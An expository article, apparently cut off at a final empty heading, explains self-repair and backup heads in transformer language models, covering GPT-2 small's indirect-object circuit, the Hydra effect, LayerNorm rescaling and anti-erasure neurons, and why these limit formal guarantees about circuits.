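# Self-repair and backup components in neural networks, and what they mean for guarantees about circuits

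## Circuits, ablation and the assumption that a behaviour has one location

Self-repair in a neural network is the partial recovery of a behaviour after a researcher disables a component that had been producing it. Components in later layers change their output and make up for some of the loss. One of the main methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts compute its answers, is to disable a component, see what the model can no longer do, and conclude that the component was doing it. That conclusion can be wrong if the network compensates. For the same reason, a proof about the small part of a model that seems to produce a behaviour may not hold for the whole model.

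In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a small language model, finishes a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here "Mary" is the correct next word. One simple way to find it is to list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. But GPT-2 small wasn't programmed to do this. Whatever procedure it uses was learned in training, so researchers have to work it out by studying the trained model.

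### How a transformer completes the sentence

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which each of the model's twelve layers reads and adds to. A layer can remove what an earlier layer added only by adding its negative.

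Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. At the last position of the example, just after "to", a head can look back at "Mary" and copy that name into the stream. GPT-2 small has twelve such heads in each layer. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole calculation as one sum:

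final residual stream = token vectors + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Each term in the sum depends on the state of the residual stream when the component read from it, so changing an early term also changes later ones. Self-repair is possible only because of this dependence.

At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit margin is the correct answer's logit minus that of a specific wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". If the two logits are 15 and 12, the margin is 3. Because each probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, the model gives "Mary" about twenty times the probability of "John" (e³ ≈ 20). Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that some name comes next, does not change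 the margin.

The model computes the logits from a sum, so each component has its own share of the margin. But the model rescales the final vector before computing the logits, and the scale depends on all the components together. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hold the scale at its value in the unaltered run so that the shares add up.

### Circuits and the three kinds of ablation

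A circuit is a subset of a network's components (heads, neurons or the connections between them) claimed to produce a given behaviour. In the example, the circuit might contain heads that detect the second "John", heads that pass this information to the end of the sentence, and heads that copy the remaining name into the stream there. These components can be in many layers.

To run a circuit by itself, researchers ablate the model's other components, which means running the model but replacing each of those components' outputs with a substitute. They cannot simply remove these components, because the circuit reads from the residual stream they write to. The choice of substitute matters more than one might think.

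Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives a way to compare zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

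If a head copies names to the end of the sentence, part of its output may be the same on every prompt of this type ("a name goes here") and part may vary ("the name is Mary"). Zero ablation deletes both parts. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the head's average output as a fixed offset, in which case zeroing it damages computations unrelated to the specific name.

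Mean ablation avoids this, but it requires choosing which prompts to average over. Suppose every sentence in the reference set follows the example's pattern, in which one of two names appears twice. The average then preserves the information that a name repeats, so the ablation leaves in place much of what the task requires. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". They also took a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

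Resample ablation would replace the head's output with its output on the Alice sentence. This substitute is a value the network actually produces, which an average may not be. But the result depends on which sentence is chosen, so researchers usually repeat the procedure with several sentences and average the effects.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. This seems right because ablations differ in how much information they remove. For example, if ablating the rest of the model preserves the prediction that a name comes next, the circuit only has to determine which name. If the ablation removes that prediction, the circuit has to supply it too, so a circuit that passes the first test may fail the second. A claim to have found "the circuit"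 for a behaviour is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation and the reference set.

The conclusion also depends on which components the researcher ablates. If the margin falls when the circuit is ablated, that is evidence that the model needs the circuit. If the margin holds when everything outside the circuit is ablated instead, that is evidence that the circuit is sufficient, and a circuit that reproduces the full model's behaviour under this second test is called faithful. A common shortcut is to run the model on the Alice sentence and paste in the circuit's outputs from the Mary sentence. If the model then answers "Mary", the circuit carries relevant information, but the rest of the model is still running and may be contributing to the answer. For this reason, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does not treat such a recovery as proof that the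 chosen heads are sufficient alone.

Completeness is a harder standard than faithfulness, which only compares the intact circuit with the full model. A complete circuit must also respond as the full model does when researchers remove the same parts from both, so a faithful circuit can still be incomplete.

### Direct and total effect

An ablation's effect on the margin can be measured in two ways. The direct effect is the change in output when all other components keep their original values, and the total effect is the change when later components can change in response. In this made-up example, head A is in an earlier layer than head B, and each column gives the components' shares of the margin between "Mary" and "John".

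| | Intact model | A zero-ablated, others held | A zero-ablated, others respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Everything else | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Logit margin | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The direct effect of ablating A is −2.8 and the total effect is −1.4. Self-repair is the part of the direct effect that later components make up for, here 1.4, or half. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) computes it the same way, as the measured score minus the score expected if no later component responded: 1.6 − (3.0 − 2.8) = 1.4. If later components had instead responded to the loss of A by lowering the margin further, below the expected 0.2, self-repair would be negative.

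A margin of 0.2 would make the two names almost equally likely, whereas at 1.6 "Mary" is still about five times as likely as "John". Judging by the total effect alone would make head A seem half as important as it is in the intact model.

The direct effect can also miss components that matter. The next-token prediction comes only from the last position. A head that detects the repeated "John" writes at the position of the second "John", and another head has to move its information to the last position. Its direct effect on the margin is therefore zero, however much the model depends on it. McGrath and colleagues note that components in the middle of a circuit generally act through other components, while those at the end have the large direct effects.

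### Certificates and contracts

Everything so far concerns measurements on particular prompts. A researcher who tests a thousand sentences with different names and finds a positive margin every time can reasonably predict that the next one will work too, but they haven't proved it. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input, or every internal value, in a stated set.

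Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual form of the problem. A program called a verifier receives a network, a condition on the inputs and a description of the outputs that would count as unsafe. It must either establish that no permitted input leads to an unsafe output or report that one exists. The set of permitted inputs is often continuous, for instance all vectors within a small distance of a given one, so no amount of sampling could exhaust it. For circuits, Hadad and colleagues define a property of this kind:

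‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with the other components fixed at chosen values, Z is the set of inputs and δ is the largest disagreement tolerated. They define a second property in which the inputs are a few fixed points and the proof has to cover every value that the other components could take over a whole region. Both properties are much stronger than agreement on a sample. Neither covers anything outside the stated set, so a proof about shopping sentences would not extend to legal ones.

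Proving properties of a large system as a whole is usually infeasible, so engineers split the work with contracts. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a module's inputs and G is a guarantee about its outputs that holds whenever A does. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a car that must stop at red lights. The contract for the brakes and vehicle is that if the signal is "red", the speed reaches zero within three seconds. The contract for the camera's neural network is that every image within a certain distance of a known example receives the same label as that example. Together, these contracts establish that the car stops at red lights, at least for images in the proven regions, without requiring anyone to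 analyse the brakes and network at once.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, put the logic in a single line. To show that a system containing a network N is safe, prove two things:

ψ(N), and for every f, if ψ(f) then the system containing f is safe

ψ is the network's contract. In their example, a network steers a car in a crosswind using the current and previous sensor readings, x₀ and x₁. The contract requires that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output plus 2x₀ − x₁ lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The second proof then shows that the car stays on the road with any controller whatsoever that meets this condition, given limits on the wind and on sensor error. It uses nothing else about the network.

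The argument works because the controller can affect the car only through its output. Daggitt and colleagues therefore draw the module's boundary around the entire network, and they regard its inside as having no meaningful decomposition. Circuit research tries to supply such a decomposition. However, the argument does not extend to a contract for a single circuit, because a circuit has no sealed boundary. Hundreds of other components may read from the same residual stream and write to it.

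### The single-location assumption

The single-location assumption is that the identified circuit computes the behaviour and nothing else in the network does. If true, it would make up for the missing boundary. Twenty heads scattered over ten layers still count as one location if they are the only components involved.

Tests of faithfulness bear on the first half of the premise. The second half, "nothing else", means that components outside the circuit contribute nothing to the behaviour, both in the intact model and after someone changes the circuit. If head A in the table above is the circuit, this is close to true in the intact model, where A supplies 2.8 of the 3.0, but plainly false after A is removed.

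Suppose someone wants to prove that switching off head A removes the model's preference for "Mary", in the sense that the margin never exceeds 0.5. They prove that everything outside A contributes at most 0.5 on every prompt in some set. The proof may be correct for the intact model, but the other components' contributions depend on what they read, including A's output. In the language of contracts, the guarantee assumes that A writes to the stream as usual. Ablation violates that assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies. Applying the bound to the ablated model anyway means assuming that the behaviour has a single location, instead of proving that the other components still contribute at most 0.5 when A is off.

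Neural network verification has a similar gap. To save effort, a verifier may work on a simplified, "abstract" version of a network, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) requires a second proof that the result also holds for the original. A circuit running with everything else ablated is also a different network from the model people use, so a result about the circuit needs similar justification to show that it also holds for the full model. Assuming that a behaviour has one location makes it tempting to skip this step. Not every claim about a circuit needs it, though, and which safety claims do has to be decided case by case.

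There are good reasons to doubt that a behaviour generally has one location. Barez and colleagues note that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve because many behaviours depend on distributed representations and several redundant pathways. Backup components make this especially difficult. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a dormant backup as a unit whose ablation changes the output little while the components that carry the behaviour in the intact model are present, but much more once those primary components are removed. Head B in the table fits this description, as do the "backup name-mover heads" in GPT-2 small, which copy the name to the output when the usual heads cannot.

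McGrath and colleagues give a toy model of a backup that has no effect on the output until another component is ablated. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The function f is 0 if x = u, and f is u otherwise. Setting x to zero therefore makes f equal u, and y does not change. Without an intervention, f is 0 on every input and the output is the same as in a network without f, so neither a test of the intact model's outputs nor a certificate about them could distinguish the two networks.

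When one component compensates for the removal of another, it is unclear which of the two is responsible for the behaviour. If head A produces the whole effect in the intact network, and head B produces half of it once head A is removed, it is also unclear what a proof about head A establishes about the model.

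## Backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small has heads that behave much like the hypothetical heads A and B. Wang and colleagues found them by accident in 2022. They had traced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" to three attention heads that copy the name to the end of the sentence, and they ablated all three at once to check whether they had missed any others. If those heads produced the preference, the logit margin between the two names should have collapsed, but it fell by only 5%.

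### How the heads find "Mary"

Researchers call the task indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names from a list of 100 and various places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the average margin was 3.56, and the model scored the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

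Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here "John".

| Class | Heads | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | looks back at the first "John" and signals a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | records that the word before was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | finds that record and signals a repeat |
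| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | steers the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | "to" | copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | "to" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | "to" | copies a name when the name-movers are off |

The duplicate-token and induction heads write their signals at the second "John", so the S-inhibition heads have to move the information to the end of the sentence, where it changes which name the name-movers attend to. An attention head computes a query from the residual stream at its own position and attends most to the earlier position whose key best matches that query. The S-inhibition heads write into the name-movers' queries and weaken the match with "John". The name-movers then attend to "Mary" instead, and they copy whichever name they attend to.

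The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the name "John" rather than the name itself. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with the outputs the same heads produced on altered sentences. When the altered sentences had random names in the same positions, the margin dropped from 3.55 to 2.45. When the altered sentences kept the repeated name but swapped the positions of the first two names, the margin dropped to −0.99, meaning the model preferred "John".

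The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. To find the heads that act on the logits, they ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three different names. They froze every other head, so the change could affect the logits only directly or through MLP layers. The resulting change in the logits is the direct effect defined earlier, except that the MLP layers can respond.

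Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, sharply lowered the margin when patched (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero). These are called name-movers. In a separate test of whether they copy names in general, the input name was among their top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name-movers, raised the margin because these heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

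### Eight heads that take over

After ablating the three name-movers, Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the altered model. Heads that had raised the margin only slightly now contributed most to it. The negative heads suppressed "Mary" less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now promoted it.

"Interpretability in the Wild" labels eight heads as backups because they belonged to no other class and had a direct effect above 2% after the ablation. The paper calls this choice arbitrary and reports that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit.

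The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 act like weak name-movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to "John" and favours it. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", and the paper describes it in one place as copying that name and in another as writing negatively. "Backup name-mover" therefore describes how a head responds to a particular ablation and is a poor guide to what it does otherwise. The researchers suspected that the backups exist because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, but they left the question open.

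### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backups raised the worry that the circuit might be missing other components too. Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for checking this. Let F(C) be the average margin when every head outside circuit C is mean-ablated. M is the full model, and M∖K is the model with a set of heads K ablated.

- C is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- C is complete if |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
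- C is minimal if, for every head v in C, there is some set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

The last condition, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to affect performance, though possibly only after other heads are removed. The paper's own example shows why other heads may need to be removed first. Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits, C₁ and C₂, and either can do the task alone. C₁ by itself is then faithful. But if we ablate C₁ in both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty while the model can still do the task through C₂, so C₁ is incomplete. The two subcircuits together are complete. They are also minimal, even though ablating any single head has no effect, because every head in C₁ becomes essential once C₂ is ablated, and vice versa.

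Wang and colleagues compared the 26-head circuit with a simpler circuit of 13 heads that has no backup or negative heads. The 26-head circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the full margin, while the simpler circuit's gap is only 0.1. The simpler circuit is therefore better by faithfulness alone.

The 26-head circuit does better on completeness, however. When the name-movers are ablated, the 13-head circuit has no heads left to copy "Mary", while the full model performs almost as well as before. The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers ablated whole classes of heads or random sets of them.

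The 26-head circuit failed a harder version of the test. It has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues also searched for damaging ones, adding heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. They found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full margin, and gaps about as large for the 13-head circuit. One of the sets they found contains two name-movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Most of the sets mixed classes in this way, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. Adding the backups had fixed the known omission, but the circuit still lacked something they couldn't identify.

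The minimality test shows how much a backup's importance depends on which other heads are active. For six of the eight backups, the researchers first ablated the name-movers and, in most cases, some other backups. Removing the backup being tested then lowered the circuit's margin by between 0.12 and 0.42. The largest drop came from removing 11.2, the head that favours "John" in the intact model. For the other two, 9.0 and 11.9, the drop was only 0.04 each, about 1% of the full margin.

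All of these scores have two limits. F is an average, so a circuit can still look faithful when its margin is too high on some prompts and too low on others. The circuit also consists only of attention heads, with the MLP layers left running throughout. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP layer except the first, the margin fell to −1.1, so the model clearly needs those layers for the task, but the circuit does not explain what they do.

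### The hand-off, measured again in 2026

GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use it and the indirect-object task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task because the model gets some prompts right and others wrong, the answer is a single token, and the circuit has earlier findings to compare against. But an AI system that has read about the circuit can name its parts without analysing anything, so the task is a doubtful test of whether AI systems can find circuits by themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a description of the circuit by GPT-5 that refers to the heads reported in published work. Its overview lists name-movers, S-inhibition heads and earlier copying heads, but not the backups.

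*Conditional Co-Ablation*, which proposes a way to search for backups, notes that GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit is the only one with documented backup heads to check the results against. It measured how much each group of heads contributes directly to the margin, before and after zero-ablating the name-movers. The last row of this table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Intact model | Name-movers ablated |
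|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| 3 name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 |

The name-movers had a direct effect of 2.52, but ablating them caused a drop of only 0.28, so later components compensated for roughly 2.24, or 89%, of that effect. The figure is approximate because the final rescaling differs between the two runs. Increased contributions from the backup heads account for 1.11 of the 2.24, about half. The rest came from heads outside the backup list, whose combined contribution went from negative to positive.

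The loss of 0.28 is 11% of the margin, compared with the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. The newer measurement used one sentence template and zero ablation instead of fifteen templates and mean ablation.

The values in the intact column may also explain why the 13-head circuit was so faithful. The circuit left out both the backups, which raise the margin, and the negative heads, which lower it, and these omissions probably almost cancelled out.

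Ablating the name-movers and their backups one at a time understates their combined effect. The individual drops in margin add up to 0.30 for the name-movers and 0.37 for the backups, so if the eleven heads worked independently, ablating all of them would lower the margin by 0.67. It actually fell by 1.30, or 1.9 times as much, while for random sets of the same size the joint drop was close to the sum of the individual drops. Ablating the backups as a group lowered the margin by only 0.30, so each group looks dispensable as long as the other is running.

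Even so, a margin of about 1.27 remains after all eleven heads are removed, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the model still gets 71% of the prompts right. Adding the known backups to the circuit therefore doesn't justify claiming that the behaviour has a single location.

To test whether the growth of the backups helps maintain the margin or merely accompanies the recovery, the researchers ablated the name-movers and held the eight backups at the outputs they have in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' response helps maintain it. The drop is smaller than the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution grew, perhaps because other heads compensate for the frozen backups.

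The response is also gradual. When the researchers turned the name-movers down in steps of a quarter, the average damage from ablating one backup rose steadily, from 0.047 with the name-movers fully on to 0.104 with them off. In the toy network of McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, the backup contributes nothing until an intervention occurs. "Dormant" is slightly too strong a word for a head like 10.6, which already directs 0.29 of its attention to "Mary" in the intact model and adds 0.07 to the margin. Its contribution grows to 0.21 once the name-movers are gone.

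The list of eight may not be final. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also picked out likely backups without ablating the name-movers, by looking for heads that attend to "Mary" and are built to copy names but contribute little. Of the five it found, three are on the original list and two, 11.1 and 11.6, are not.

### Copy suppression

Two of the heads outside the backup list were already known as negative name-movers, which lower the logit of the correct answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained this seemingly odd behavior by studying what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary text.

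Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because they tend to predict repeats of words already in the text. Head 10.7 then attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It occurs only when earlier layers are predicting a word that has already appeared in the text.

Much of their evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. They also removed everything the head does except copy suppression and found that 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions on web text remained. Copy suppression is therefore a general behavior of the head that also appears in the "Mary" task.

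In that task, the name-movers predict "Mary", and "Mary" has already appeared, so the negative heads lower its score, though not by enough to change the answer. If a researcher ablates the name-movers, the negative heads have much less of a prediction to suppress. They then suppress "Mary" less, and the margin partly recovers even if no head starts copying "Mary". But reduced suppression can only bring a head's contribution up to zero, so it can't by itself explain why Wang and colleagues saw head 10.7 begin to favour "Mary".

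To measure how much of the self-repair works this way, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the margin before and after ablating the name-movers, then calculated each head's share of the total change. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. That fits reasonably well with the 2026 figures, in which about half of the recovery came from heads other than the backups, although the two studies measured recovery differently.

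The negative heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers the predicted word's score, it leaves less for head 11.10 to suppress. Ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the word more, so this compensation lowers the predicted word's score.

When the name-movers predict "Mary", the backup heads attend to "Mary" less, whereas the negative heads attend to it more. After the ablation, these shifts in attention reverse, so the backups copy "Mary" more and the negative heads suppress it less. Both changes raise the margin. McDougall and colleagues found this pattern by multiplying together the weights that carry the name-movers' output to the later heads' queries.

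McDougall and colleagues tested whether backup heads and negative heads both respond to how strongly the residual stream already favours "Mary". They removed the direction that raises that name's score from the name-movers' output before it reached the later heads' queries. Most of the backups hardly changed, and even the negative heads depended on that direction only partly. The backups must be responding to some other part of what the name-movers write, but the researchers couldn't say what that part represents.

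## How much of an ablation later layers undo, and how

In GPT-2 small, later components made up for about 89% of what the three name-movers had contributed. That figure is from one small model, one task and one sentence template, so it is weak evidence about networks in general. McGrath and colleagues (2023) instead ablated whole layers of a much larger model as it recalled facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text. Most later measurements build on these two studies.

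### Whole layers and the Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each need a fact to complete, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). For each prompt, they measured how much each layer affected the logit of the intact model's most likely token, after subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary.

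They then resample-ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time at the last position. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they averaged the results over replacements from 15 other prompts.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, and outside the late layers the two weren't well correlated. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer deletes what it writes towards the answer and may also break later layers that read its output.

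To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct effect of every later layer after the ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 promoted the answer much more strongly than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

Many of the late MLP layers instead lower the logit of the answer that attention layers are promoting, which the researchers call erasure. When the attention layer was ablated, these MLP layers lowered the logit less. This weaker erasure also raises the logit, but without any other component replacing the ablated layer's function.

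The compensatory effect adds up both kinds of change. For an ablation of attention layer m:

compensatory effect = Σ ΔDE (attention layers after m) + Σ ΔDE (MLP layers from m onwards)

ΔDE is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The MLP sum includes layer m because, in this model, each layer's MLP runs after its attention.

Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the answer's logit. After we ablate it, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.3, and a later MLP layer's rises from −1.0 to −0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6 instead of 2.0.

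Across all the prompts, direct and compensatory effects were closely related only in the intermediate layers. Ablating early layers does a lot of damage, but these layers have almost no direct effect to compensate for. The last layers have direct effects, but few layers come after them to compensate.

Compensation followed the direct effect from prompt to prompt most closely at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The share of the loss that the network restores is a separate quantity, which depends on the slope of the line relating compensation to the direct effect. That slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

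The mix of responses also changes with depth. Attention layers account for much more of the response to early ablations, but by layer 22 the MLP response is the better predictor. At layer 23, almost all of the response comes from MLP layers erasing less. The 92% figure therefore comes from a layer where later layers do very little to replace what was removed, so the name "Hydra", which implies regrowth, fits poorly there.

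Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain GPT-2 small's backups, but this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain its self-repair. The study's single ablations also couldn't show whether a later layer that promotes the answer more strongly is also replacing information that the ablated layer would have sent to other layers. McGrath and colleagues thought that finding out would take more detailed experiments with several ablations at once.

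### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating whole layers is coarse, and factual prompts are a small part of the text a model processes, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on more varied text. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B, an open research model, on a million tokens of The Pile, the text collection it was trained on. They repeated the measurements on other sizes of Pythia and on GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

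They used resample ablation and measured self-repair in the usual way, but on the logit of the correct next token instead of a margin:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If ablation reduces a head's direct effect from 1.0 to nearly zero, ΔDE is about −1.0. If the logit falls by only 0.3, self-repair is about −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7.

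A negative value indicates self-repair if the head had been lowering the correct token's score, because later components compensated for the ablation by lowering it again. If the head had been raising the score, a negative value means later components did worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage and do not count as self-repair.

Each head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so the researchers averaged over the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. In all the models, later components partly made up for ablating many of the heads in later layers, though ablating these heads still lowered the correct logit by a small but noticeable amount on average.

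The results for individual tokens are much less consistent. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads, 22.11 and 20.6, clearly undergo repair on average, but the amount varies enormously between tokens, from hardly any to more than the direct effect. When repair exceeds the direct effect, the model gives the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. For head 20.14, which has large direct effects, Rushing and Nanda saw no clear relationship between the direct effect and the change in the logit.

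Removing single heads produces the same noise seen in earlier results from removing whole layers. This counts against the suspicion that the earlier results were noisy because removing a whole layer is such a drastic change. It also rules out any simple rule such as "later layers repair 70% of every late head".

Some of the variation may come from the ablation itself. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that zero, mean and resample ablation all remove an uncontrolled amount of signal that varies from prompt to prompt. The same procedure may remove part of a component's signal on one prompt and reverse the signal on another, so even a perfectly regular compensation mechanism would look erratic.

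### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

When Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head and froze every later component except the final normalization, some of the repair remained. They had expected attention heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of it. The final normalization, called LayerNorm in many models, divides the final residual vector by a number S proportional to the vector's length.

The repair happens in three steps:

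1. The head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the vector, especially when several components predict the same token.
2. Ablating the head therefore shortens the vector, and the divisor falls from S to a smaller number, S′.
3. The model divides everything that remains by this smaller number, so the remaining contributions count for more.

For a head with no other components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive:

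Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

The second bracket is what remains of the logit without the head. So the amount of repair depends mainly on the other components' contributions and very little on the head's.

If the correct token has a logit of 10 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating a head with a direct effect of 1.0 produces a repair of 0.02 × 9 = 0.18, or 18% of the loss. If the direct effect is only 0.1, the repair at the same ratio is 0.02 × 9.9 ≈ 0.2, about twice the loss, so the logit rises. Repair can therefore overshoot even when no component changes what it does.

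Rushing and Nanda ablated head 11.2 in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation.

They also tested another head in the model's last layer. Pythia models run the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel, so only the normalization comes after this head and could repair its ablation. Zero-ablating the head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token. The researchers recommend either freezing the normalization factor or avoiding zero ablation, although for at least one head in GPT-2 small, the three ablations changed the factor by similar amounts.

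Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They divided the rescaling repair by the direct effect on each token, then clipped the ratios to between 0 and 100%, because a few extreme ratios would otherwise have dominated the average. An average of 30% after clipping could mean 30% repair on every token, or full repair on three tokens in ten and none on the rest. They describe the number as directional and don't claim it is precise.

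The paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1.0 and total repair is 0.7, of which rescaling supplies 0.3, then rescaling restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for 43% of the repair.

### Neurons that stop erasing

The second mechanism is the reduced erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole MLP layers. Each of the thousands of neurons in an MLP layer adds its own vector to the residual stream, so each has its own direct effect. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible for the reduced erasure.

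Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The head's direct effect was 1.0, so the formula gives self-repair of 0.7, as in the earlier example, even though no component has started promoting the token. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Copy suppression in GPT-2 small is the same pattern in attention heads.

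This repair depends on the neuron responding to the head. If both were responding separately to some earlier signal, the neuron would keep subtracting after the ablation.

In Pythia-160M, the researchers ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP layer. For each of the 2% of tokens where that layer repaired the most, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. On most of these tokens, the neuron had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the score, so an analysis of the whole layer would have hidden the erasing neurons.

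A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but when Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8, the top repairing neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

They gave no overall figure for anti-erasure's share of the repair, because slight changes to the experiment could have changed it a lot. They did find that the repair from a few top neurons could often add up to most of a layer's total, but this isn't a reliable measure of those neurons' share either. By their estimate, about 60% of the final layer's neurons hardly change after an ablation, while the other 40% shift by small amounts that largely cancel out, so the top repairers can add up to more than the total repair. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron was an eraser on average, so strong repair by a neuron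 isn't always anti-erasure.

The neurons also vary from prompt to prompt. When researchers listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each token for head 10.11, no neuron made the list on more than 16% of tokens. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, by contrast, researchers identified eight backup heads that they could expect to respond across prompts.

### Newer measurements

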